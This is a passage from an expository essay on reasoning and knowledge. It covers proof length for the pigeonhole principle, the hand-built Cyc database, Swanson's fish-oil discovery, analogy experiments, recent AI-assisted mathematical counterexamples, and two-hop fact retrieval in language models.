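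In 2002 Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis compared many of the forms of compiled knowledge by how much space each needs and which questions it makes quick to answer. Some forms make it easy to check whether the knowledge is consistent, and others also make it easy to count the situations in which all of it would be true. Forms that support more kinds of question often need more space. A reasoner therefore has to choose a form with particular questions in mind, as the hackers did with their reverse phone books.

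### Pigeons and holes

The invented buffs saved space, and a good concept can similarly shorten a proof. Complexity theorists usually state the problem of the twelve letters and eleven pigeonholes with n + 1 pigeons and n holes. Each pigeon must go into a hole, and no two can share a hole.

Haken's result that the work grows exponentially with n is about a proof system called resolution. Its only rule is to infer "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". The basic statements have the form Pᵢⱼ, meaning "pigeon i is in hole j". One way to reach a contradiction is to show that the first two pigeons don't fit into any one hole, that the first three don't fit into any two holes, and so on. This takes a separate statement for each set of holes, and n holes form 2ⁿ sets. For 11 holes that is 2,048 statements, but for 1,000 holes it is about 10³⁰¹. A cleverer proof might need fewer statements, but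 the number would still grow exponentially with n.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1987 Samuel Buss found much shorter proofs of the pigeonhole principle, whose length grows only polynomially with the number of holes, n. He used the richer proof systems found in ordinary logic textbooks, which allow complicated formulas that can express how many holes are full. Tracking that count, a number between 0 and n, involves far fewer possibilities than tracking which holes are full.

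Stephen Cook had published an even simpler trick in 1976. Imagine that the last pigeon flies away, and that if there is a pigeon in the last hole, it moves into the hole the other one has just left. There is now one pigeon fewer and one hole fewer, and if no pigeons shared a hole before, none do now. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons with one hole. Cook kept the resolution rule but allowed the proof to include new letters with definitions:

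Qᵢⱼ means "Pᵢⱼ, or pigeon i is in the last hole and the last pigeon is in hole j".

Qᵢⱼ is true when pigeon i is in hole j after the move. For 1,000 holes, all the rounds together need about 333 million definitions, which a computer can easily handle. The saving comes from the definitions, since the rule of inference is the same as before.

Resolution includes no method for choosing which of the countless possible definitions to add. Aaronson thought people were, for the time being, much better than solvers at noticing patterns like this. But he warned that anyone who considers this human advantage permanent must explain what such patterns are and why no fast program could ever detect them. Programmers can also build counting into a solver, which then solves the pigeonhole problem easily.

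New concepts probably can't make every deduction short. In 1979 Cook and Robert Reckhow proved that some system has polynomial-length proofs of every truth of propositional logic if and only if, whenever the answer to a satisfiability question is "no", there is short evidence for it that a reasoner can check quickly. Most complexity theorists doubt that such evidence always exists. If they are right, every system, however rich its concepts, lacks short proofs for some of these truths.

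## Cyc, a database of common sense written by hand

Nobody could store a table of answers to every question about everyday life, but a machine might be able to work out the answers from a much shorter list of facts and rules. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write such a list by hand. He called it Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and worked on it until he died in 2023.

Lenat wanted to improve on expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules about one narrow subject. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper from his company Cycorp, attributes their failures outside that subject mainly to a lack of common sense. A program with excellent rules about skin diseases might diagnose measles in a rusty car because nobody told it that cars don't get ill.

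### Priming the pump

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that people usually learn something new by finding something similar they already know and noting the differences. A machine that starts with very little knowledge therefore can't learn much.

Reading raises the same difficulty. In "the box is in the pen", the pen is an enclosure, but in "the pen is in the box", it is something to write with. Readers can tell because they know roughly how big these things are. Lenat (1995) claimed in *CYC* that statistics about words could not settle such cases. A machine that had to pick up common sense by reading would already need common sense to read.

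Lenat's solution was to have people write the first million or so rules, which he called priming the pump. After that, he expected the machine to start learning from text and by itself in the mid-1990s. He and Mary Shepherd thought they had little chance of success, but they saw no alternative.

Most of what the staff needed appears in no encyclopedia, because everyone already knows it. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Lenat's last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), explains how the staff found such facts by looking for what writers leave out. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", they know it refers to the barn. The staff would record that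 horses have heads and barns have roofs, and then look for a more general fact, such as "animals have heads".

A good general rule could save a lot of typing. It would have taken about a hundred million rules to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff instead linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls within the other.

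By 1995 the Cyc team had spent about 100 person-years and written roughly a million rules and facts. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus put the totals at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of rules and facts. *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 history of the project, gives 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million. On these figures, each person-year produced about 10,000 entries before 1995 and 15,000 afterwards, although some of the time went into software and work for customers. If Cyc had begun to learn mostly on its own, the second number should have been far larger. Growth does seem to have sped up later, since Lenat counted only 15 million entries in 2017, but in 2023 people were still checking every new entry by hand.

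### A fact, a rule and a deduction

The staff wrote their entries in CycL, a language based on formal logic. With simplified names, a fact and a rule look like this:

- `(daughter Ruth Mia)` means that Mia is Ruth's daughter.
- `(implies (and (isa ?X Person) (parent ?X ?Y)) (loves ?X ?Y))` means that if X is a person and a parent of Y, then X loves Y.

The question marks show that X and Y can stand for anyone, so the rule covers every parent and child.

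Suppose Ruth watches Mia take her first step. Is Ruth smiling? No single entry contains the answer, but Lenat and Marcus showed how six common-sense rules lead to it:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so Ruth loves Mia.
2. People who see something happen know who did it and what they did, so Ruth knows that Mia took a step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so Ruth is happy.
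4. People smile when something makes them happy, so Ruth is smiling.

The program finds this argument by assuming that Ruth is not smiling and drawing conclusions until it reaches a contradiction. It can then print the steps to explain why she is smiling. The boy whose house burned down could not have given such steps for the fire. If Mia had walked the day before, the argument would fail, as it should. But people had to write every rule in the chain and word the rules so that they fitted together.

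None of these rules is always true. For example, Ruth may be too busy with her camera to smile. Cyc therefore treats nearly all its entries as true by default, collects arguments for and against an answer, and usually prefers the more specific arguments. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but Lenat and Marcus supposed that most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc concludes that he probably speaks Basque.

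This works best for short arguments. Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were as reliable as each of the historian's 300 claims, all hundred would be correct only about 37 per cent of the time.

### Vampires in fiction and in fact

Like exceptions, outright contradictions are a problem for a database of common sense. Someone discussing *Dracula* has to accept that vampires exist in the novel but not in the world. If a machine stored both "vampires exist" and "vampires do not exist" as plain facts, standard logic would let it deduce any statement.

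At first the staff put all the entries into one large pool. Later they assigned each one to one or more microtheories, which are contexts with their own assumptions. Each microtheory should be consistent within itself, but it need not agree with the others. With `ist` for "is true in", the two claims about vampires become:

- `(ist DraculaMt (thereExists ?X (isa ?X Vampire)))`
- `(ist RealWorldMt (not (thereExists ?X (isa ?X Vampire))))`

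These statements no longer conflict because they apply to different contexts. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories. Some were for fiction, and others covered particular years, places, activities or people's beliefs.

This concession was sensible because nobody could check tens of millions of entries for consistency at once. When a new entry seemed to contradict an old one, a program alerted the staff, who could often put the two in separate contexts.

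Like Cherniak's compartments in human memory, microtheories can separate facts that belong together. In the novel Dracula, bite victims bleed because the ordinary rules about skin and blood still apply, but dead people don't always stay dead. Somebody has to tell the machine which rules carry over. Connecting the microtheories also took a lot of work. Lenat compared them to the plates in a suit of armour, which meet at a small number of individually made joints.

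Splitting the database also doesn't guarantee that each part is consistent. In *Evaluating CYC*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2016) suspected that staff might have used the same symbol in slightly different senses. Two entries could then conflict even though each was true as its writer meant it, and only a very careful reader would notice.

### Saying more or reasoning faster

Microtheories reduce how much a machine has to consider at once, but reasoning can still be slow. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalled that Lenat seemed at first to think the main problem was searching for correct inferences. The difficulty of that search depends heavily on the language in which the facts are written.

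Brachman and Levesque (1984) gave the classic demonstration in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*. They studied a small language for descriptions such as "a person who has a child and whose children are all doctors". The task was to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. A program can do this in about n² steps for descriptions of length n. They then added a way to narrow a relation, so that "child" could become "child who is a lawyer". This made the task at least as hard as checking a set of sentences for contradictions. They called the amount of computation needed "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language.

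In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued that the same trade-off explains many of the differences between systems for storing knowledge. Much of the computation comes from allowing incomplete information. In teaching slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) imagined 30 pairs of equations where all we know is that at least one equation in each pair is true. A program that goes through the cases has to solve 2³⁰ sets of equations, which is more than a billion. An ordinary database avoids this because users can't enter a statement that one thing or another is true without entering which.

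One response is to use only languages in which reasoning is always fast. Doyle and Patil objected that such restrictions make a supposedly general system too limited for general use. They thought designers should weigh how useful a system's answers are against how much computation they take, instead of considering only the worst case.

Lenat had also tried a simpler language and found it too limited. He wanted Cyc to be able to fully represent sentences like "Anna thinks Ben hopes that Clara will resign", so he chose a very expressive language and looked for other ways to make Cyc fast. The trade-off between expressiveness and speed applies only to programs that always find the right answer. Lenat accepted that Cyc might sometimes fail to find a conclusion that followed from its facts, so it could be both expressive and fast.

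### A thousand shortcuts

The speed came from specialised reasoners, each of which handles one kind of problem. Cyc had 20 of them by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Many use their own copies of the facts, stored in a form suited to the problem they handle.

One reasoner handles questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. A general method might have to go from the city to the state, the country and so on, through dozens of links. The specialised reasoner works out in advance which places contain which others, then looks up the answer in a table. A chain of 12 places contains only 66 such pairs, so the table is small enough to build. Other reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Whenever one reasoner makes progress, all of them can try the simpler problem that remains, until they solve it or run out of time.

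Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any question but was so slow that the program used it only as a last resort. In a footnote to his last paper, Lenat wrote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that his team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Cyc clearly shows the difference between having facts and being able to use them. Its theorem prover had access to everything in Cyc, yet contributed nothing for decades. When Cyc reached the right answers too slowly, the staff showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The staff often turned the experts' tricks into new reasoners. So Cyc could use its facts quickly where somebody had given it a quick method, which fits Aaronson's suggestion that much of knowledge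 consists of such methods.

### What customers got

In *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough* (2017), Lenat wrote that "knowing a lot of facts is at best a limited substitute for understanding". Google then had 70 billion facts, while he said Cyc's 15 million entries could answer trillions of trillions of trillions of questions in a few steps. That number is less impressive than it sounds, because one of his questions was how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, and any reasoner can produce endless conclusions of that sort.

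Some of the work was more useful. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request in English, and the system was meant to explain why it selected each patient. In another project, Cyc looked for chains of causes that might link a genetic mutation to a disease. One chain led to early osteoporosis and implied that the patient would also have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

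Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA and Goldman Sachs among the other clients. It quotes Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later worked at Google, as saying that techniques rooted in the project have touched most people's lives.

Davis reasoned that the customers must have been fairly satisfied, because they had paid the bills for 30 years. But he could not tell what they were satisfied with. A hospital might get good results mainly from medical rules that Cycorp wrote for it, in which case Cyc's common-sense facts would have contributed little. Few AI researchers outside the company used Cyc, and Davis reported that most of the field regarded it as "a very elaborate failure".

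### Why it never learned to read

Cyc's hand-written knowledge never enabled it to learn the rest on its own. Lenat and Marcus conceded in 2023 that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that it was often too slow, and that it handled English worse than a chatbot.

Perhaps Cyc still had too few facts. This is hard to refute, since someone can always say the next ten million will be enough. But Lenat had expected the process to start at a million facts, and it had not started at 30 million. That counts against his original bet, even if some larger number would have worked.

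Cycorp's secrecy makes it hard to tell the other explanations apart. The company published few examples of what Cyc could do, and the public version from 2012 contained only about two million facts, mostly about which things are kinds of other things. Outsiders also found the system hard to use. Davis proposed that, for each question Cyc got wrong, evaluators ask whether it lacked the knowledge, or had it but reasoned too weakly, took too long or preferred a bad argument. He knew of no published evaluation of this kind. Secrecy can explain why nobody outside the company knows which of these faults mattered most, but not why people were still entering the facts by hand.

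The knowledge may also have been in the wrong form. Lenat and Marcus conceded that even English might be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and a logical language is unlikely to do better. Or the mistake may have been to put off having the machine learn for itself until people had written down enough knowledge. Lenat was wrong that a machine needed a hand-built store of common sense before it could learn to read, since language models learned from text without one and now routinely work out which meaning of "pen" a sentence uses. Their success doesn't show which of his choices did more harm, because the models differ from Cyc both in how they store knowledge and in how they get it.

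By the end, Lenat hoped that language models could help Cyc with its English. His team asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether you had touched a blue object in Paris on 25 September 2022. The translation looked nearly right at first, but it represented the date as touching the object. Lenat and Marcus still thought that correcting translations like this might be easier for Cyc than reading English on its own.

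## Published facts that nobody had joined, from fish oil to AI discoveries

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for conclusions that nobody had drawn from published facts. In 1986 he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes overreact to cold and turn white, then blue, then red. He got the idea from two sets of medical articles, without running an experiment.

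### From fish oil to cold fingers

The articles about fish oil reported that it makes blood thinner, red blood cells more flexible, and platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, less likely to clump together. The articles about Raynaud's included a few reports that patients' blood was thick, with stiff red cells and platelets that clumped readily. Swanson reasoned that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's, since it changes the features of the blood that are abnormal in the condition.

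Swanson pointed out in *Medical literature as a potential source of new knowledge* (1990) that the two sets of articles did not cite each other. A specialist could have read everything on one subject without seeing the other half of the argument. He called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists others he found in the same way, including a link between magnesium and migraine.

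His method links a disease, A, to a treatment, C, when no article connects them directly. The researcher looks for some B, such as thick blood, that one set of articles connects with A and another set connects with C.

Accounts of where he started differ. According to *EpiphaNet*, he began with Raynaud's, found the reports about blood, and then searched articles about blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, which led him to fish oil. According to *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, he did not search in this open-ended way. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes him comparing titles about fish oil with titles about Raynaud's by hand. In that version, he had already chosen fish oil as a candidate and only had to find the connection.

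His conclusion did not strictly follow from the published facts, so somebody had to test it. Thick blood might be a harmless side effect of Raynaud's, or fish oil might thin it too little to matter.

Researchers at Albany Medical College tested fish oil in 32 patients and published the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Some patients took 12 capsules of fish oil a day and the others took olive oil, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which. The researchers cooled the patients' hands and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in one finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Among patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, the cold no longer set off an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive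 oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

In a 1989 letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Swanson presented the trial as support for his approach. The trial was small, and EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* still calls the evidence for such supplements preliminary. But he had found a hypothesis worth testing that nobody had published.

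### Half a trillion pairs

A collection of n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. A million facts make about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. Someone who checked one combination a second would need about 16,000 years for the pairs and more than five billion years for the triples.

These numbers grow only polynomially, so the task counts as feasible by the usual convention, and a computer can list all the pairs. But nearly all the pairs are worthless. Most facts about the diet of herring, for example, have nothing to do with most facts about contract law.

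A million facts form about 500 billion pairs. Suppose that one pair in a billion leads to a discovery, and that a checker recognises all 500 of these good pairs but wrongly approves one in a thousand of the others. It will then approve about 500 million bad pairs along with the good ones. If the next step is a clinical trial, this checker is useless, even though it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A reasoner with many facts lacks a way to choose which combinations to consider and a quick, reliable way to check them.

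Looking only for pairs with a shared B narrows the search but still leaves a long list. *Extending the mutual information measure* describes a program that started from Raynaud's and ranked everything connected to it by the number of shared links. Fish oil came 1,025th. When the program started from migraine, magnesium came 166th. A second ranking method put both even lower. Doctors already knew about some of the connections ranked above them, but a researcher working down the list would still have taken a long time to reach fish oil.

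New articles also arrive faster than anyone can compare them with the old ones. When *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* appeared, the medical database MEDLINE held more than 16 million references and was gaining over 2,000 a day. Pairing each new article with every earlier one would give about 32 billion new pairs a day.

### The general and the tumour

Swanson's two facts were in different journals, but people can also fail to connect two things that are both in their own memory. Gick and Holyoak showed this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) with a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their strength adds up only where they meet.

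Before seeing the puzzle, some of the students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general sends small groups down different roads so that they arrive at the same time.

In one experiment, the students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test. After a short break they all got the tumour puzzle, but only some got a hint that one of the stories might help. In another experiment, the students memorised only the fortress story and got the hint after trying the puzzle. The table includes both complete and partial solutions.

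| What the students had | Students who found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 4 of 50 |
| The fortress story to look back at, and a hint | 36 of 47 |
| Three memorised stories and a hint | 11 of 12 |
| Three memorised stories and no hint | 3 of 15 |
| The fortress story memorised alone, no hint yet | 7 of 17 |
| The same 17 students after a hint | 13 of 17 |

Of the three students who succeeded with three stories and no hint, two gave only a partial solution and said they had not thought of using the stories. So perhaps only one of the 15 made the connection. Most of them failed to think of the general while they were thinking about the tumour. They had not forgotten the fortress story, because students with and without the hint recalled about the same amount of it. The reasoning was not too hard either, since 11 of 12 students managed it with the hint.

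The students learned from the very short hint that the three stories were worth searching, but not which one mattered or how to use it. Without the hint, they had no reason to search those three rather than everything else they knew.

Noticing a resemblance can also mislead people. In another experiment, students had to think of their own plans for capturing the fortress, and many suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. These students were more likely than the others to suggest spreading the rays over time, which doesn't work because the healthy tissue gets the same dose as the tumour.

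The groups were small, and all the students worked on the same puzzle. But Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that students did much better with the hint.

### Patel's question

Language models have memorised far more published facts than any person. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist in an interview why the models had not, then, made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a possible cure. In February 2025 the economist Alex Tabarrok repeated the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* and said Patel had not received any good answers.

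Tabarrok's own answer in 2023 was "I think they have, we just haven't asked them," but by 2025 he was less sure. If his first answer was right, models should produce new connections once people ask them the right questions.

Another reply is that people miss such connections too. Nobody has memorised as much as a language model, so we can only guess what Patel's imaginary person would notice. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students noticed no connection after memorising three stories, and the microbiologists Cherniak described went at least a decade without asking whether moulds release something that stops bacteria.

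This makes the models' failure less surprising but does not fully explain it. Gwern pointed out in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) that tens of millions of people had been using chatbots seriously since late 2022. Even if models rarely made such connections, there should have been a few examples by then.

Gwern suggested two things that models lacked. They could not learn from experience after their training, and they did no thinking in the background. People sometimes have an idea in the shower about something they haven't considered for years, while a model works only on the question in front of it. Gwern proposed giving models something similar, which he called a day-dreaming loop:

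1. Pick two stored facts or ideas at random.
2. Ask a model to look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Ask another model to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, so that later rounds can build on them.

Because of the last step, Gwern thought it might be enough to combine two ideas at a time. If a discovery needs three facts, and two of them already make something interesting, the loop can store that combination and add the third later. It would miss only discoveries whose parts look worthless until all are combined.

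The loop would be expensive. Gwern roughly guessed, based on the human brain, that background thinking might take up to 20 times as much computation as ordinary work, and he doubted that many customers would pay 20 times more for an occasional insight. If the loop chose facts at random, even a large budget would cover only a small share of the possible combinations. At a tenth of a cent per combination, going through every pair from a million facts once would cost $500 million, and going through every triple would cost about $170 trillion.

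### Forgotten answers to open problems

The next year, people began giving models hundreds of questions at a time. Many came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems that Paul Erdős posed across more than a thousand papers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, started giving batches of these problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

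On Christmas morning Barreto announced a proof for Problem 333. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. A January 2026 paper led by Google DeepMind reported that a model had gone through 700 problems the site listed as open, solved four of them, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. These nine were a simple kind of undiscovered public knowledge, since the question and the answer were both in print and someone only had to put them together.

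Barreto and Price also learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made each problem sound easier than it was. Price gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to look for mistakes, and repeated this until the solution seemed correct. He didn't know enough mathematics to judge the results himself, so the pair had to find mathematicians willing to read them.

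### Points exactly one unit apart

The best-known of these problems dates from 1946. If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős found that shrinking the grid gives more pairs of points one unit apart. In a large grid with squares of side 1, most points have 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If you shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, each of those points has 16 neighbours one unit away instead of four. Replacing 65 with a number that has more prime factors of the right kind gives even more neighbours. Erdős showed that the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than n in this way, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought that for any positive δ, however small,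 the number of pairs would not exceed n to the power of 1 + δ once n was large enough.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements of n points, with n as large as you like, that have at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs.

The model relied on published ideas from algebraic number theory. The points of a grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists study many richer systems of this kind, and had known for decades how to build infinite sequences of them that stay manageable as they grow. Erdős had used one system with more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger systems.

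Nine mathematicians checked the argument and discussed it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Will Sawin, explained why people were unlikely to find it. The natural first step is to replace the grid with one richer system and let the number of points grow. This gives the same result as Erdős's grid whichever system you choose, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of systems. Gwern's loop could easily have missed this discovery, because an obvious intermediate step gives no improvement.

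Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had once looked for a counterexample. He had thought of using larger and larger systems, but found the idea frightening because it takes a lot of time and often fails. Most experts believed the conjecture and did not look for a counterexample. The model's written reasoning was mostly about finding one. The model tried ideas from many parts of mathematics and dropped most of them quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

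Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the same nine people could have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier and spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But without the proof they would have had no reason to meet. She also warned that one success doesn't show how often models claim proofs that turn out to be wrong, and complained that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work.

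Timothy Gowers suggested measuring how hard a proof is by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. A hint of k bits can save an expert from trying up to 2ᵏ possibilities, so ten bits can replace about a thousand attempts and 40 bits about a trillion. His first hint for this problem was to look for a counterexample. This hint is only one bit, but it was valuable because he had never thought of doing so himself. He guessed that the complete set would be fairly short, and much shorter than the set for a related Erdős conjecture, whose proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz needed several surprising ideas.

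OpenAI's staff chose the collection of problems, but nobody told the model which parts of mathematics to connect. Sawin then simplified the proof by noticing that a single prime was enough, and showed that δ can be as large as 0.014.

A second system later reached the same central idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access, with a record of partial results and failed attempts carried over between rounds. By then people knew that the conjecture was false, so the effort was less likely to be wasted. The second result still suggests that the first discovery was not a fluke of one model.

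### Three points that land in the same place

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to move every point of a space to a new position. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes the space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never merges points that are very close together. The conjecture, open since 1939, held that another polynomial map can always undo such a map.

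On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check the three points by hand in a few minutes, and the determinant takes only a little longer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had a computer-checked proof within about a day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

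Finding the map was much harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 coefficients that all have to cancel. The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust. Tao therefore thought it very unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a map.

It is unclear how much of the work was recall and how much was search. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Alpöge had not published his prompts or the model's output that July. The article suggests that the main difficulty was finding a good way to search an enormous number of possible maps, whereas the unit distance proof depended on connecting two fields.

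Again a person had picked the problem, this time Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago. He told Fortune (2026) that current models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". The formulas settle the question, but someone who has only checked them is a little like the boy who knows that faulty wiring burned down his house but doesn't understand how wiring can start a fire.

Mathematicians soon found part of the explanation. In Tao's version, the starting point represents a linear polynomial and a quadratic one, and the map multiplies them to give a cubic. A cubic usually has three different roots, and any of them could have come from the linear polynomial, so three different starting points lead to the same cubic. A small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so you can still tell which root came from the linear polynomial. The map therefore never merges points that are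 close together.

Tao still had no fully satisfying explanation for one remarkable step in the construction, but the existing explanation was already useful. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits a geometric account by the mathematician Speyer and uses the resulting construction to produce counterexamples in every higher dimension. Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs.

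A couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, Cook asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, and Claude replied that no counterexample had been found (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). A Claude model had produced the counterexample in one session, but that did not enable Claude to recall it in another. Gwern was right that models don't automatically learn from what they do, but they can evidently still make discoveries.

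### Which reply has held up

The premise of Patel's question is no longer true. The unit distance proof is the kind of discovery he was asking for, one that came from a new connection between distant areas of published knowledge.

It also supports the reply that people miss such connections. Number theorists had the tools for the geometers' problem, but for decades nobody connected the two, much as nobody had connected the articles about fish oil and Raynaud's.

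These discoveries also support Tabarrok's first answer, since the models made them after people gave them specific problems. But asking was not enough. In January 2026 Google DeepMind's model solved four of 700 open problems, or about 0.6 per cent. In May a newer system solved nine of 353, or about 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars each. The problem sets differed, so the comparison is rough, but better models probably explain part of the increase. A model from 2023 would probably have made no progress on the unit distance problem, even if someone had asked it to try.

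The results give less support to Gwern's idea that models need to daydream. None of these discoveries came from pairing facts at random. The models searched widely, but each search had a definite goal supplied by a person or a list. The goal made it much easier to choose which facts to combine, as the hint did for Gick and Holyoak's students. Tests of whether models can combine two facts they know also supply the question, so they don't show whether a model would have thought to ask it.

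Gwern was more interested in discoveries that nobody would know to ask for, and these cases don't settle whether AI can make them. Mathematics is also an unusually good place to search because results can be quick to check. A reader can test Alpöge's three points in a few minutes, while the fish-oil trial needed 32 patients and 17 weeks.

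## Language models that know two facts and fail to combine them

The AI discoveries in mathematics came from models that could write out long reasoning before they answered. A language model that has to answer at once may fail to combine even two facts that it can state separately. For example, it can name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as Lennon's wife. But if it has to reply with only the name of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it must identify Lennon without writing his name. For years, models often got questions of this kind wrong.

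### Two look-ups in a single pass

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. It turns the words into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers a little. The output of the last layer determines the next word. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the largest current models at around 100 layers. The model's knowledge is in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that control what each layer does. A fact seems to be stored mostly in a few neighbouring layers, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024).

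To answer the question about "Imagine" in one pass, a model has to do these things in order:

1. The lower layers process "the performer of Imagine" and produce numbers that represent John Lennon.
2. Higher layers use those numbers to look up Lennon's spouse.
3. The top layers turn the result into the words "Yoko Ono".

Suppose the fact about "Imagine" is in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's marriage is in layer 10. By the time the model has identified Lennon, it has already passed the layer that stores whom he married. If each fact sat in one random place, two facts would be in the right order half the time, three facts one time in six, and four facts one time in 24. A model may hold copies of a fact in several layers, which improves these odds. But each look-up still uses some layers, and the model has a limited number of them.

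Writing the first answer down removes this limit. Once the model has written "The performer is John Lennon", those words are part of the text, and the model starts again from the bottom layer to predict what comes next. It can now use every layer, including layer 10, for the second look-up. How many look-ups it can chain then depends on how much it can write and how often it makes a mistake.

Real models don't always work this way. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes findings that a model often retrieves the middle answer, such as Lennon, but then fails to use it in its higher layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the look-ups happen in order, and describes models that seem to recall the later fact directly. A model can also use several methods at once. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found a two-step route alongside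 shortcuts straight from the question to the answer.

### Facts that work in one direction

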